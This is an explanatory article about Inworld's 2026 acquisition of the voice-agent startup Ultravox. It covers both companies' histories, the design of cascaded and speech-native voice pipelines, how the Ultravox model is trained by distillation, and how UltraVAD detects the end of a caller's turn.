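# Inworld's Acquisition of the Voice AI Startup Ultravox

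## The acquisition, the two companies and the parts of a voice agent

Inworld announced on 30 September 2026 that it had acquired the Seattle startup Ultravox, but did not disclose the price. Inworld is based in Mountain View, California, and sells voice models and AI hosting to app developers. Ultravox runs a platform for building voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with people and can carry out tasks during them, such as looking up an order or booking an appointment. Ultravox's customers had been able to give their agents Inworld's voices since January 2026. Stiffler (2026), in *Seattle voice AI startup Ultravox, formerly known as Fixie, acquired by Inworld*, reported the sale for the technology news site GeekWire on 2 October, which is why some accounts date it to October.

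### The terms Inworld announced

Inworld announced the acquisition in a post titled "We have acquired Ultravox to Advance Realtime Voice AI", which appears in Releasebot's running collection of the company's posts, *Inworld Release Notes* (2026). To explain the acquisition, Inworld wrote that it had seen how the two companies' technologies complemented each other when they worked together on text-to-speech (TTS), the step in which a model turns written words into spoken audio. According to Inworld, Ultravox brings experience in speech understanding, reasoning and completing tasks, along with tools for handling turn-taking and interruptions in live conversation. Inworld brings models that speak and transcribe, and the infrastructure to run models fast enough for consumer apps.

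Inworld promised developers "better speech-to-speech experiences". A speech-to-speech service takes in audio and returns audio, and the term covers several quite different internal designs. In a banner on its website, above posts such as *Voice AI Trends for 2026*, Ultravox gave the purpose of the sale as "to accelerate its speech-to-speech research and voice agent capabilities". Neither statement commits Inworld to a design or a date, though the company promised further details "in the coming weeks".

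Inworld wrote that "Ultravox team members who have joined Inworld will continue developing the platform," which leaves open whether the whole team joined. It did not say how many had moved or name any of them. It quoted Zach Koch, whom it described as Ultravox's co-founder and former CEO, as calling Inworld "the right home for Ultravox and the right team to take it further". Inworld did not state Koch's plans. His remark sounds somewhat like a handover, but it does not establish that he left, and neither does the word "former", since a chief executive who sells a company usually loses the title whether or not he stays.

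Existing customers got firmer promises. Their agents would keep running, they would keep their accounts, and they would not have to migrate anything or change any code. Support would come from Inworld and from members of the team that built the platform. On the day of the announcement, Inworld also moved its built-in voices on Ultravox to Realtime TTS-2, its newest voice model, at no extra cost. The voice IDs that developers' programs use to pick a voice stayed the same. Developers could now steer a voice with instructions in ordinary language, for example to slow down while explaining a complicated step.

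These promises have two limits. Inworld warned that pacing and intonation might differ under the new model, so an agent that used one of these voices could sound a little different from one day to the next even if its developer changed nothing. The assurances also cover only the present. Inworld required no migration "as part of this announcement", and for customers who use other suppliers' voices it wrote that "nothing changes today". The only customer it quoted was Akhilesh Damaraju of Equal AI, which is building a personal assistant that manages phone calls for people in India. He was using Inworld's voice technology before the sale, so he had an obvious interest in seeing one company own both products. The announcement offers no evidence of how customers who use competing suppliers' voices felt about the news.

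Besides omitting the price and the headcount, Inworld did not say whether it had bought the whole company or mainly its technology and contracts; the announcement's opening sentence describes Ultravox as a platform. Inworld did not commit to what Ultravox's customers would pay per minute or how long the platform would remain a separate product. It also did not mention the published versions of the Ultravox model. Ultravox had advertised that model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. Developers who rely on it that way have no Ultravox account, so Inworld's promises to account holders do not cover them.

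### From Fixie to Ultravox

Ultravox began in 2022 as Fixie, a startup with a different product. It first drew wide coverage in March 2023, when it raised a $17 million seed round. GeekWire named four co-founders in its report on the round, and SiliconANGLE (2023) gave their roles. Matt Welsh, a former principal engineer at Google who had also led engineering at the machine learning startup OctoML, was chief executive. Justin Uberti, another Google veteran, was chief technology officer. Zach Koch, who came from Shopify and Google, ran product, and Hessam Bagherinezhad was chief AI officer.

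Redpoint led the investment, and Pulse 2.0's *Fixie Raises $17 Million To Help Companies Integrate LLMs Into Software Stacks* lists Madrona Venture Group, Zetta Venture Partners, SignalFire, Bloomberg Beta and Kearny Jackson as the other investors. Madrona was partly betting on someone it knew. In *Agents of Change*, the firm wrote that it was working with Welsh for the third time. When Stiffler reported the sale three and a half years later, he gave the company's total funding as the same $17 million, so Ultravox seems to have announced no other round before the sale.

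Fixie's first product connected large language models to other companies' software. A large language model (LLM) reads text, or numbers standing for text, and writes a reply one piece at a time. By itself it has no access to a firm's stock list or calendar. According to SiliconANGLE, Welsh's idea was for developers to wrap an existing data source in a small amount of code and attach it to whichever language model they liked. The resulting agent would take a question in English, from a person or another agent, and translate it into a call to the outside system. Redpoint's *The Ink* suggested using such agents for meeting coordination, customer support, reporting and inventory processing. Engineers now call a model's request to outside software a tool call, and tool calls remained central to the company's work after it changed direction.

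The change of direction became public in June 2024 with the first Ultravox model. In *Ultravox*, published on 10 June, the software developer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted the project's description of the model as "a multimodal Speech LLM built around a pretrained Whisper and Llama 3 backbone". Whisper is a speech recognition model from OpenAI, Llama 3 is a language model from Meta, and the backbone is the existing language model on which such a model is built. Willison compared Ultravox to half of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had demonstrated a few weeks earlier, because it could take audio as input but still needed a separate text-to-speech engine to answer aloud. He found the demonstration impressive, particularly how quickly it responded.

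The company probably changed direction internally before then. Koch (2025) wrote in *Meet Ultravox* that June that Ultravox had been the company's full-time focus "for the past couple of years". Taken literally, that would put the start within months of the seed round. Ultravox gave its reason on a recruitment page, *Careers at Fixie*. People interrupt and talk over each other, the company wrote, and until language models could cope with that, they would stay confined to situations where typed chat is good enough.

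Koch's post of 25 June 2025 also made Fixie.ai's new name, Ultravox AI, official. It introduced Zhongqiang Huang as Ultravox's co-founder and chief research officer, with a doctorate that combined cognitive linguistics and speech processing. Coverage from 2023 does not list Huang among the four founders, so "co-founder" seems to refer to the voice project and not to the original company. *Fixie.ai*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, describes Koch as chief executive of the renamed firm, so he had either moved up from his product role by the time of the post or was about to.

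By 2026 Ultravox mainly sold Ultravox Realtime, a hosted service that runs the model and its phone or app connections. The first 30 minutes of conversation were free and the rest cost $0.05 a minute. Developers who needed more than five calls at once could buy a $100 monthly plan. At the end of 2025 the company told its customers that their number had grown 18-fold in a year and that its busiest day had been 38 times larger than the busiest of 2024. Without a starting figure, these ratios give little indication of the size of the business that Inworld acquired.

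### From game characters to voice models

Inworld is a year older than Ultravox. It started in video games and later moved to voice models, although its founders had worked on talking software long before. Contrary Research's *Inworld AI* names Ilya Gelfenbeyn, Kylan Gibbs and Michael Ermolenko as founders. Gelfenbeyn had launched a voice assistant for phones and then API.ai, a platform with which developers could build their own conversational programs. Google bought API.ai in 2016 and renamed it Dialogflow. By 2019 it had more than a million developers, according to Inworld's own timeline. Members of the founding team also worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on the models that became Gemini.

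They founded Inworld in July 2021 to make characters. Intel Capital's *Inworld AI Closes $50M Series A to Populate Video Games* (2022) describes a studio that let writers with no programming skill give a character a personality, memories and habits, then place it in a game built with the Unreal or Unity engine. Section 32 and Intel Capital led the $50 million round in August 2022, which brought the company's total funding to about $70 million. Gelfenbeyn, then chief executive, spoke of populating virtual worlds with characters, and of guides and brand representatives who could form relationships with users. Investors were already interested in speech, and Intel Capital's *Pushing the boundaries of immersive characters* called voice one of the most promising applications in artificial intelligence.

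Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go, launched a mixed reality experience made with Inworld in May 2023. Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership with Inworld on game dialogue that November, and Nvidia and Ubisoft showed people talking to Inworld characters in March 2024. Gelfenbeyn stepped down as chief executive in January 2024 and later appears as executive chairman, with Gibbs running the company.

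Inworld released its own voice model, TTS-1, in June 2025, the same month Fixie took the name Ultravox. GamesBeat's *Inworld AI launches TTS-1 text-to-speech AI model* reported that Inworld put an inaudible watermark in the audio so that others could identify it as AI-generated. Inworld published the technical report and training code a month later. After that, it gave its games business less prominence when describing itself. In early 2026, Inworld listed companion apps, education, health and wellness among its main uses, and named customers such as the language tutor Talkpal and the religious app Bible Chat.

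By the summer of 2026 Inworld sold nearly every component that a voice agent requires. In the press release for its June price cuts, Inworld listed text-to-speech, transcription, hosted language models, a router that passes requests on to other companies' models, and rented processors. According to the same release, Inworld had raised more than $117 million from investors including Lightspeed Venture Partners, Founders Fund, Kleiner Perkins and Microsoft's M12 fund. That was about seven times as much as Ultravox had raised. The release also gives a valuation of $500 million but no date for it, so the figure may come from an earlier round.

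On 21 January 2026, Ultravox (2026) announced that developers on its platform could use Inworld's TTS-1.5 voices, in 15 languages, and could assign voices they had cloned with Inworld to Ultravox agents. Until the end of February, it offered a credit of one dollar for every 60 minutes of calls that used an Inworld voice, up to $100. Calls cost five cents a minute, or three dollars an hour, so the credit returned a third of the price. In these calls, Ultravox's model interpreted the caller's request and generated the answer, and Inworld's model converted the answer to speech.

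### One question through a voice agent

An example of how the usual kind of voice agent handles a question shows why two companies could divide a conversation this way. Suppose a customer phones a shop and asks, "Has my order shipped yet?"

The phone delivers the question as a stream of numbers that measure the sound wave, commonly 16,000 a second. Nothing in the stream marks where the words begin or end, so the agent's software has to make two judgments as the numbers arrive. Voice activity detection (VAD) determines whether each stretch of audio contains speech or only noise, such as a passing car. Turn detection, also called endpointing, determines whether the speaker has finished or only paused. An agent that treats every silence as an ending will interrupt a customer who begins "Has my order…" and stops to look for the order number.

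Once the software has decided that the turn is over, the chain proper can do its work:

1. A speech-to-text (STT) model turns the recorded speech into written words. Many engineers write ASR, for automatic speech recognition, and mean the same thing.
2. A large language model reads the transcript, together with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Since it cannot know whether this parcel has left the warehouse, it issues a tool call that names the shop's order system and supplies the order number. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the result as text, and the model then writes a reply: "Yes, it left this morning."
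3. A text-to-speech model turns the reply into audio, which travels back over the network to the caller's phone.

An agent built this way is a cascaded pipeline. Inworld wrote in a June 2026 post that most voice agents are cascaded pipelines, that each part usually comes from a different supplier, and that every handover between parts adds delay. It added that many of these agents go silent whenever the model makes a tool call.

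Delay matters more in a voice agent than in typed chat. According to Inworld, people leave a gap of 0 to 300 milliseconds between turns in conversation. In a 2026 post, Ultravox set a looser target for agents of about one second from the end of the caller's speech to the start of the reply. Ultravox calculated that, to meet this target in a cascaded pipeline, the language model must produce its first token (a word or part of a word) within about 500 milliseconds, because transcription and speech synthesis need the rest of the time. Ultravox also noted that the most capable language models can take several seconds to reason before they answer, so many developers of voice agents were still using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2024 and 2025 and are less capable but respond sooner.

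Engineers often compare systems by time to first audio, the delay before the first sound of a reply. The figure means little unless the reader knows when timing started. A test of a text-to-speech model alone may start timing when the model receives the finished sentence, but a caller's wait starts at the last word of the question and also includes turn detection, the language model and the network.

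Koch objected to more than the speed of the cascaded pipeline, which he called a "Frankenstack". In one of his examples, a customer in India who is talking about food delivery mentions Zomato, a delivery company. A transcription model that uses only the sound may write "tomato", and the language model then works from the wrong word because it has no access to the recording. Koch wrote that Ultravox's model avoided the mistake because it used the earlier conversation to interpret the audio. He also complained that a transcript leaves out how a person speaks. A caller who hesitates before reading out a credit card number and one who reads it briskly produce the same text, although a human clerk would notice the difference.

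These are a seller's arguments, and the one about speed is overstated. Koch described a pipeline "waiting for every component to finish", but Ultravox later calculated the delay using the time to the language model's first token, not its last. That only makes sense if the text-to-speech model can start on the opening words before the language model finishes the reply. This overlap saves considerable time. According to figures Inworld published in October 2026, one of its hosted models takes about a second to generate a 200-token reply after it starts. Delays still add up in a well-built pipeline, but they are mostly the time each part takes to start.

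The complaint about errors also needs some qualification, since Ultravox conceded that modern transcription is "usually fairly accurate". The loss of tone is harder to answer, because more accurate transcription of the words would not restore it. A cascaded pipeline also lets developers use the strongest available language model, an advantage Ultravox acknowledged when it courted developers who used such pipelines. They can also replace one part without disturbing the others.

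Ultravox sold an alternative built on a speech language model, which takes in audio directly, without a written transcript. This removes the transcription step but still requires text-to-speech, which is why the company had a use for Inworld's voices. The two designs are hard to tell apart from the outside. Inworld's Realtime API, the service it described in June, also accepts and returns audio over a single connection, but internally it runs transcription, a language model of the developer's choice and text-to-speech in sequence. GPT-4o, which Willison used as a comparison in 2024, has another design, in which one model handles both audio input and output.

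| Service | What the language model receives | What produces the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Inworld's Realtime API (June 2026) | A written transcript | A separate text-to-speech model |
| Ultravox Realtime | The caller's audio, in a converted form | A separate text-to-speech model, from Inworld or another supplier |
| GPT-4o, as OpenAI demonstrated it in 2024 | The caller's audio, in a converted form | The same model |

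A company could fairly describe any of these as speech-to-speech, so Inworld's stated aim for the acquisition is less definite than it sounds. Inworld wrote that it would bring speech understanding, reasoning and expressive voice generation "closer together", which could mean connecting Ultravox's model more tightly to Realtime TTS-2 or building a new model that does all three.

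## How the Ultravox model understands speech without a transcript

Ultravox built its model by joining two networks that other organisations had already trained: the audio encoder from OpenAI's Whisper and the backbone, which generates the reply. Ultravox placed a much smaller network, the projector, between them to convert the encoder's output into the kind of input the backbone accepts. The model never transcribes the caller's speech. Whether it also uses the way the caller spoke is less clear and depends on how Ultravox trained it.

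### From the sound wave to the reply

Suppose the customer's question, "Has my order shipped yet?", lasts two seconds. At 16,000 measurements a second, the recording is a list of 32,000 numbers. Whisper's software converts them into a spectrogram, which gives the sound's energy at different pitches every 10 milliseconds, or 200 times in two seconds. The encoder's first layers merge neighbouring steps into 100 frames, or 50 for each second of speech. Its remaining layers adjust each frame based on the others, because the same sound can belong to different words. Each frame is a vector, or list of numbers. Ultravox's diagram of an early version shows vectors of 768 numbers.

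Whisper would normally pass the frames to its decoder, the half of the model that writes the transcript. Ultravox's code loads the encoder and ignores the decoder, so the software never has to choose between "tomato" and "Zomato" before the language model has taken the rest of the conversation into account, which is the advantage Koch described.

Fifty vectors a second would make a long input for the backbone, so the projector shortens it. In the model code that Ultravox published, the projector joins every eight neighbouring frames end to end. A hundred frames do not divide evenly by eight, so the code adds four frames of zeros and ends up with 13 long vectors. Each covers 160 milliseconds of speech, about the length of a short syllable, and in the early version would hold 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers. The projector then transforms each long vector x into a vector y that the backbone can read:

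y = W₂ · norm( g( W₁ · norm(x) ) )

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. W₁ produces 4,096 numbers under the default Ultravox settings in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The function g, called SwiGLU, splits these into two halves of 2,048 and uses one half to strengthen or weaken the numbers in the other. W₂ converts the result to the backbone's vector length, which is 4,096 for the smaller Llama models. The norm steps rescale the numbers so that loud or unusual frames do not outweigh the rest. The second norm came after W₂ up to v0.4.1, and Ultravox moved it to the position shown here in v0.5.

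A language model normally begins by looking up a vector for each token of text. Ultravox's software puts a placeholder in the prompt where the caller's words belong, then overwrites it with the 13 audio vectors. The backbone receives one sequence, with the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation as text vectors and the new question as audio vectors. It then works as it would in a typed chat, writing text that includes any tool call to the shop's order system. A separate text-to-speech model speaks the reply.

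During a live call, Whisper's encoder normally cannot finish until the caller stops talking, because it adjusts each frame using the whole recording, including later audio. Ultravox's code has an optional mask that makes the encoder process each block of audio using only that block and earlier ones, which would let it start while the caller is still talking. Ultravox listed training with this kind of masking among the changes in v0.5. The code applies the mask only if someone sets a block size, and the published material does not establish whether the hosted service does so.

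### Training the model to answer as if it had read the words

A backbone trained on text has no use for vectors from an untrained projector. Ultravox could have taught it to handle them by having it transcribe recordings, but chose a method called knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. Here the model being copied is the backbone itself, working from a written transcript. The model card for v0.7, in which Ultravox confirmed the method, and the published code together give the following procedure:

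1. Ultravox takes a recording that already has a transcript, mostly from collections made for speech recognition.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a continuation of the transcript, for example a reply to a question.
3. The backbone processes the written transcript and the continuation. At each position in the continuation, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. This is the text run.
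4. The same backbone processes the audio vectors followed by the same continuation. This is the audio run.
5. The training software adjusts the projector so that the probabilities in the audio run move closer to those in the text run.

The quantity that the software reduces, the loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

L = (1/N) · Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log[ pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ]

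Here t is a position in the continuation, N is the number of positions, and v runs over every token in the backbone's vocabulary. pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t in the text run, and qₜ(v) is its probability in the audio run. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and at one position their probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10% in the text run and 40%, 30% and 30% in the audio run. That position would add about 0.13 to the sum, but it would add nothing if the probabilities were the same in both runs.

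The software computes both sets of probabilities from the backbone's raw scores, called logits, after dividing them by a temperature τ. Ultravox's configuration code sets τ to 2 by default, which makes the probabilities more even. A split of 60, 30 and 10 percent becomes roughly 47, 33 and 19, so the projector also has to reproduce the backbone's less likely choices. The code can add a second term of the same form for the last position alone, which puts extra weight on ending the reply at the right point.

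Matching probabilities gives the projector far more information than matching a single correct word. It also makes the quality of the continuations less important, because the targets are the probabilities that the backbone assigns as it processes them. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations even for v0.7, which has a much larger backbone.

Ultravox keeps the backbone frozen throughout this process, so training does not change its weights. The corrections pass back through the backbone to the projector, and the backbone retains its ability to handle text, follow instructions and call tools. According to Ultravox's public code repository, a developer can fine-tune the backbone on new knowledge and keep the existing projector. Replacing the backbone with a different model requires a new projector, because each model represents words differently.

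At first Ultravox froze the Whisper encoder as well. The v0.3 *Model Card for Ultravox* lists the projector, which the company also calls an adapter, as the only part trained. Training v0.4 this way took two to three hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. From v0.5 on, Ultravox also fine-tuned the encoder, according to that version's *Model Card for Ultravox*. Training on the same number of processors then took about 100 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 70-billion-parameter one. This is still far less computing than training a language model from scratch, which helps explain how a company that had raised $17 million could keep releasing new versions.

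The recordings came largely from public sources. For a 70-billion-parameter version of v0.4, the *Model Card for Ultravox* lists LibriSpeech (read audiobooks), Common Voice, People's Speech and a set of spoken instructions called AnyInstruct. Ultravox later added speech translation data and, in v0.6, recordings of noise. This version learned to output the word "noise" in double brackets in response to noise or unclear speech, so that the agent's software need not treat background sounds as questions. In tests reported in the v0.6 *Model Card for Ultravox*, the Llama 3.3 70B version flagged 98.5% of noise recordings but only half of the recordings of unintelligible speech, while its predecessor flagged none of either.

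### From Llama 3 to GLM 4.6

Retraining the projector takes little compute, so Ultravox could change the backbone whenever a better open-weight model appeared. The first release, in June 2024, used Llama 3. The main versions since then are as follows.

| Version | Released | Main backbone | Whisper encoder | Parts Ultravox trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.3 | Mid-2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Small | Projector |
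| v0.4 | September 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Medium (70B version) | Projector |
| v0.5 | 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Large-v3-turbo | Projector and encoder |
| v0.6 | 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Large-v3-turbo | Projector and encoder |
| v0.7 | December 2025 | GLM 4.6 | Large-v3-turbo | Projector and encoder |

Ultravox made most of its backbone changes to support tool calling. In September 2024, it added tool support to its hosted service and made the 70-billion-parameter model the default; the 8-billion-parameter model could not call tools. *Upgrades to Model, Tools Performance, and Docs* (2025) explains that Ultravox moved v0.4.1 to Llama 3.3 in January 2025 to improve tool use and follow instructions more closely. In v0.6, it offered several backbones, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

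Ultravox also added a large amount of Hindi speech to that version's training data. This addition reduced the share of words that the Llama 3.3 70B variant got wrong on one set of Hindi recordings from 18.9% to 11.4%, but increased the share in Spanish, German and Chinese.

Ultravox (2025) announced v0.7 on 4 December. The company wrote that customers liked the speed of the service but wanted an agent that followed instructions better and called tools more reliably. It compared the leading open-weight models and chose GLM 4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It found GLM 4.6 substantially better than Llama 3.3 70B at both tasks. Ultravox (2025) also told developers who used the Qwen version that GLM 4.6 was more accurate with numbers and other precise information. This accuracy may matter as much as general intelligence for an agent that takes down order numbers and card details.

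GLM 4.6 has 355 billion parameters, five times as many as Llama 3.3, the model it replaced. Each of its expert layers contains 160 small sub-networks, called experts, but the model uses only a few of them for any one token, which limits how much its size slows it down. Llama 3.3 uses all its parameters for every token. Ultravox said that v0.7 ran about 20% faster on its own infrastructure, but did not say how much of this came from the new backbone. The company made v0.7 the default on 15 December 2025 and let customers stay on the Llama version, since prompts written for one backbone may need changes to work well on another.

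The published file for v0.7 has only 0.7 billion parameters because Ultravox's code saves only the trained parts, not the frozen backbone, GLM 4.6. Anyone who wants to run the model also has to download GLM 4.6 and find hardware large enough for it.

Ultravox does not seem to have announced a successor to v0.7, which was still the newest model on its blog in late October 2026, after the acquisition was announced. However, Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, lists an April 2026 score for *Ultravox-GLM-4P7*, a model whose name suggests that Ultravox had tried GLM 4.7 as a backbone. Ultravox also reused the projector in UltraVAD, a model that detects when a caller has finished speaking.

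### Whether the model uses tone of voice

Suppose the agent tells the customer the parcel will come on Thursday, and the customer answers, "Oh, that's great." A pleased customer might say this quickly, with rising pitch. One who needed the parcel by Wednesday might say it slowly and flatly and drag out the last word. A good clerk would ask the first customer whether there was anything else, and would apologise to the second and look for a faster delivery. The transcript is the same in both cases because it leaves out pitch, loudness and timing, so a language model that reads it can detect the sarcasm only if the customer has already mentioned the Wednesday deadline.

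Ultravox's model receives the recording, so the difference is at least present in its input. In a 2026 post on Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents, the company listed "preserved vocal nuance" among the benefits of switching from a cascaded pipeline. Ultravox (2025) had called the loss of such context "fundamentally unfixable in the component stack".

But the training does little to make the model use this difference. Suppose both recordings of "Oh, that's great" were in the training data with the same continuation. The backbone would receive the same three words in each text run, so the target probabilities pₜ would be identical. The loss would be lowest if the audio run also gave identical probabilities for both recordings. A model that responded to the sarcasm by making an apology more likely would have a higher loss than one that responded only to the words. The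 method therefore trains the model to respond to speech as the backbone would respond to a transcript, which leaves it with the same weakness in handling tone that Ultravox attributes to its competitors.

Despite this argument, the model may still respond to tone. Some intonation reaches a transcript as punctuation. For example, "You're sending it today?" and "You're sending it today" differ only in pitch when spoken, and training encourages the model to distinguish them if the transcripts include question marks. Tone can also help identify words in a poor recording. Some information about emotion may pass through the encoder and projector by accident, even though the loss does not train the backbone to use it. Ultravox might also have trained the hosted model in ways it did not publish, but the v0.7 model card describes the same distillation method as earlier versions and mentions no emotion-labeled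 data.

Ultravox claims less in its technical description than in its marketing. In the code repository, Ultravox wrote that connecting audio directly to the language model would allow it to understand cues of timing and emotion "in the future". That page may be out of date, since it still gives Llama 3.3 70B as the default. But the tests in the v0.7 model card do not show that the model now understands these cues. They cover spoken logic puzzles, general questions, translation and transcription, all of which a model can answer from the words alone. A suitable test would play the same sentence in two tones and compare the replies, but neither the v0.6 nor the v0.7 card reports one. The claim that Ultravox's model responds to tone is therefore unproven, and the published training method is evidence against it.

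Meanwhile Inworld had found a way to convey some of a speaker's tone through a cascaded pipeline. Its speech-to-text model can return a voice profile along with the transcript. According to Inworld, the profile covers emotion, age, accent, pitch and vocal style, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Inworld says its Realtime API automatically sends the profile to the language model, which can then instruct the text-to-speech model to change its delivery. For the sarcastic customer, the language model might receive the three words plus a label for frustration.

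This weakens Ultravox's claim that the problem is unfixable, although the fix is crude. A label cannot show which word the caller stressed or where they hesitated, and a wrong label could make the agent apologise to a happy customer. The transcription model also handled only English when Inworld first released it as a research preview. Even so, the labels give the language model explicit information about tone that it can use without special training, and nothing in Ultravox's published method does the same.

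### Three designs that companies sell as speech-to-speech

Inworld's Realtime API is a cascaded pipeline, as Inworld's *Realtime API (WebSocket)* and the code that connects Pipecat to the service confirm. A developer opens a connection and sends one message that names a transcription model, a language model and a voice. Inworld's *Realtime API overview* explains that the service also handles turn detection and interruptions, so developers don't have to.

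Keeping the transcription model, language model and voice separate gives developers more control. Inworld's *Configuring models* describes how a developer can switch to another language model mid-call, with effect from the next reply. Developers can also supply a list of words callers are likely to use, such as "angioplasty", to help the transcription model recognise them. Such a list would be an obvious remedy for Koch's Zomato example, if the developer thought to include the name. For a greeting or a legal notice, a developer can bypass the language model and have the voice read out an exact text. If an agent gives a strange answer, the developer can check the transcript to see whether the transcription or the language model was at fault.

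Inworld has made the cascade a selling point. Its *Speech-to-Speech* calls the design "cascade by design" and objects that unified models "hide the pipeline in a black box". During the same period, Ultravox told developers that the cascade was obsolete. Both companies were promoting their own products, and Inworld now owns both.

Ultravox gives up some of that control to avoid using a transcript. The projector needs access to the backbone's internal vectors, so it works only with models whose weights Ultravox can obtain. A developer cannot use it with OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, which Inworld's customers can select with a single setting. Mistakes are also harder to trace. Ultravox Realtime supplies call transcripts, but the model does not work from a transcript of the caller's latest turn, so an error in the transcript may not have caused a bad reply.

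In return, an early transcription error cannot affect the backbone's reply, and the pipeline has one fewer stage. The time saved is modest. In an advertisement for its Realtime API, Inworld listed 200 milliseconds for transcription, 400 for the language model and 180 for speech. Removing transcription from that pipeline would save about a quarter of the total at most, and in practice less, because Ultravox's model still has to run an audio encoder. The reply is also still text before it becomes speech, so Ultravox's design does not by itself make the agent sound more sympathetic. That depends on the text-to-speech model and the instructions it receives.

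OpenAI's realtime models, such as the gpt-realtime-2.1 model described in its *Realtime conversations*, produce the audio themselves. Because they don't need written text between the question and the answer, they can in principle pick up a caller's tone and match it. They can also respond quickly. LiveKit, whose software supports several designs, puts the delay at under 500 milliseconds for this kind of model and under a second for a well-built cascade. However, the developer has to accept the supplier's whole model, including its voices and reasoning. LiveKit's *Pipeline vs. Realtime* describes the cascade as the current industry standard and concludes that neither approach is right for every use.

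OpenAI itself has moved some of the reasoning out of the voice model. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of the voice mode it introduced in ChatGPT in July. GPT-Live keeps the conversation going while it hands harder questions to GPT-5.5, then works the answer into what it is saying. This avoids the choice between a fast model and a clever one, but it requires running two models.

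In November 2026, Ultravox's API documentation also allowed for calls whose main model accepts only text. Such a call would need a transcript first, which would make it a cascade much like Inworld's. The documentation does not connect this option with the acquisition, and Ultravox may have been working on it before the sale.

Ultravox once planned for its model to produce its own speech, as OpenAI's does. Its repository and the v0.6 model card described extending the backbone's vocabulary with tokens that stand for sounds, which a separate network called a vocoder would turn into a voice. The v0.7 card no longer mentions the plan, and that model still writes text. If Inworld wants to revive the plan, it now has a team with experience of both halves of the problem. The frozen backbone would be an obstacle, though, because a language model trained only to write text would have to learn to produce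 sound, and Ultravox's existing training method deliberately leaves that model unchanged.

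## How the software decides when a caller has finished speaking

Before either company's system can answer a caller, it has to judge that the caller has finished speaking. Ultravox trained a model to do this, UltraVAD, and published it in August 2025. Inworld released its own model, SAVA, in November 2026. Both companies wanted something better than the simplest rule, which treats a long enough silence as the end of a turn.

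### Why waiting for silence fails

Under the simple rule, the agent replies once its voice activity detector has found no speech for a set time. Suppose one caller says, "My number is 408…" and pauses to remember the rest, while another says, "My area code is 408." The agent should reply only to the second caller, but a timer can't distinguish the two if their silences are equally long.

Changing the timer's length does not help much. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured silences in 30 hours of English conversation. When one speaker took over from the other without overlapping, the median gap was 0.38 seconds. The median pause within a single speaker's turn was longer, at 0.51 seconds. A half-second timer would therefore go off during about half of those pauses. A much longer timer would interrupt less often but slow every reply. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026),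 a paper on speech recognition for live conversation, traces this dilemma to Raux and Eskenazi (2008).

People avoid the dilemma by not waiting for silence. In *TurnBench*, a post for Sesame, the voice AI company that led the work, Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues noted that a person needs about 600 milliseconds to plan a single word, longer than the usual gap between turns. Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, using wording and intonation to predict when the turn will end.

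Software can use the same clues, but each approach has drawbacks. In *UltraVAD is now open source! Introducing the first context-aware, audio-native endpointing model*, a post for Ultravox, Li described systems that judge a transcript of the caller's words. These systems have to wait for the transcription and lose the caller's intonation. Other systems, such as Pipecat's Smart Turn, analyse the sound directly but consider only the caller's latest turn. If the caller says only "408" in that turn, even a human listener could not tell whether the caller had finished without knowing whether the agent had asked for an area code or a phone number.

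### How Ultravox trained UltraVAD

Ultravox first tried a yes-or-no classifier. Each training example contained the previous turn, the caller's latest turn and a label, true or false, for whether the caller had finished (Li, 2025, *Context-aware, audio-native endpointing*). After the question "How's the weather looking?", the answer "It was warm today" was labeled true and "It was, um—" was labeled false. Ultravox got the labels from another company's language model, such as GPT-4o.

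Li reported three problems with the classifier. It handled context badly, because numbers, lists and partial sentences can look complete in isolation, and Ultravox found it hard to collect enough examples to cover every such case. It also depended on labels from a model that judged endings poorly in languages other than English, and Li said the first version could not support Spanish, for example. Finally, some turns are ambiguous, and forcing a yes-or-no label on them added noise to the training data.

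For the second version, Ultravox replaced labels with next-token prediction, which language models already do. It generated artificial multi-turn conversations and put a special end-of-turn token at each point where a speaker could properly stop. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict every token in these conversations, including the end-of-turn token.

In one such dialogue, the user answers the weather question with "It was, um- warm today", and the end-of-turn token comes after "today". Training on this example makes the token less likely after "um" and more likely after the full sentence. When similar words end the turn in some training conversations but not in others, the model learns a probability in between, so Ultravox no longer has to label ambiguous turns as either finished or unfinished. Because the model processes the whole conversation, the agent's question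 can affect whether it treats "408" as a finished turn.

This version had learned only from text, so Ultravox then attached the projector from its main model, already trained on noisy speech, and fine-tuned it on artificial dialogues. Like the main model, this version receives the caller's latest turn as audio and the earlier conversation as text.

Token prediction also made it easier to add languages. Ultravox translated its conversations, including their end-of-turn tokens, and trained on the results. It repeated this until the model covered 26 languages, including Hindi, Japanese, Danish and Spanish. Li argued that translation preserves the likely stopping points better than having a language model label each new set from scratch. That is plausible for grammar, but translation does not capture how speakers of each language time their turns. According to Eskimez and colleagues, the average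 gap between turns is about 7 milliseconds in Japanese and 470 in Danish, so the same pause can mean different things in the two languages. Ultravox's *Model Card* for UltraVAD recommends adjusting the model by language, but its published results do not show each language separately.

### From a probability to a decision

Once UltraVAD has processed the caller's audio, the software converts the raw score z of each possible next token into a probability and reads off the one for the end-of-turn token:

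P(end) = exp(z_end) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

Here v again runs over the whole vocabulary. The agent replies if P(end) is above a threshold and otherwise keeps listening. Ultravox recommends a threshold of 0.1. If P(end) were 0.40 after "My area code is 408" and 0.03 after "My number is 408" (both numbers are invented), the agent would answer the first caller and wait for the second to continue.

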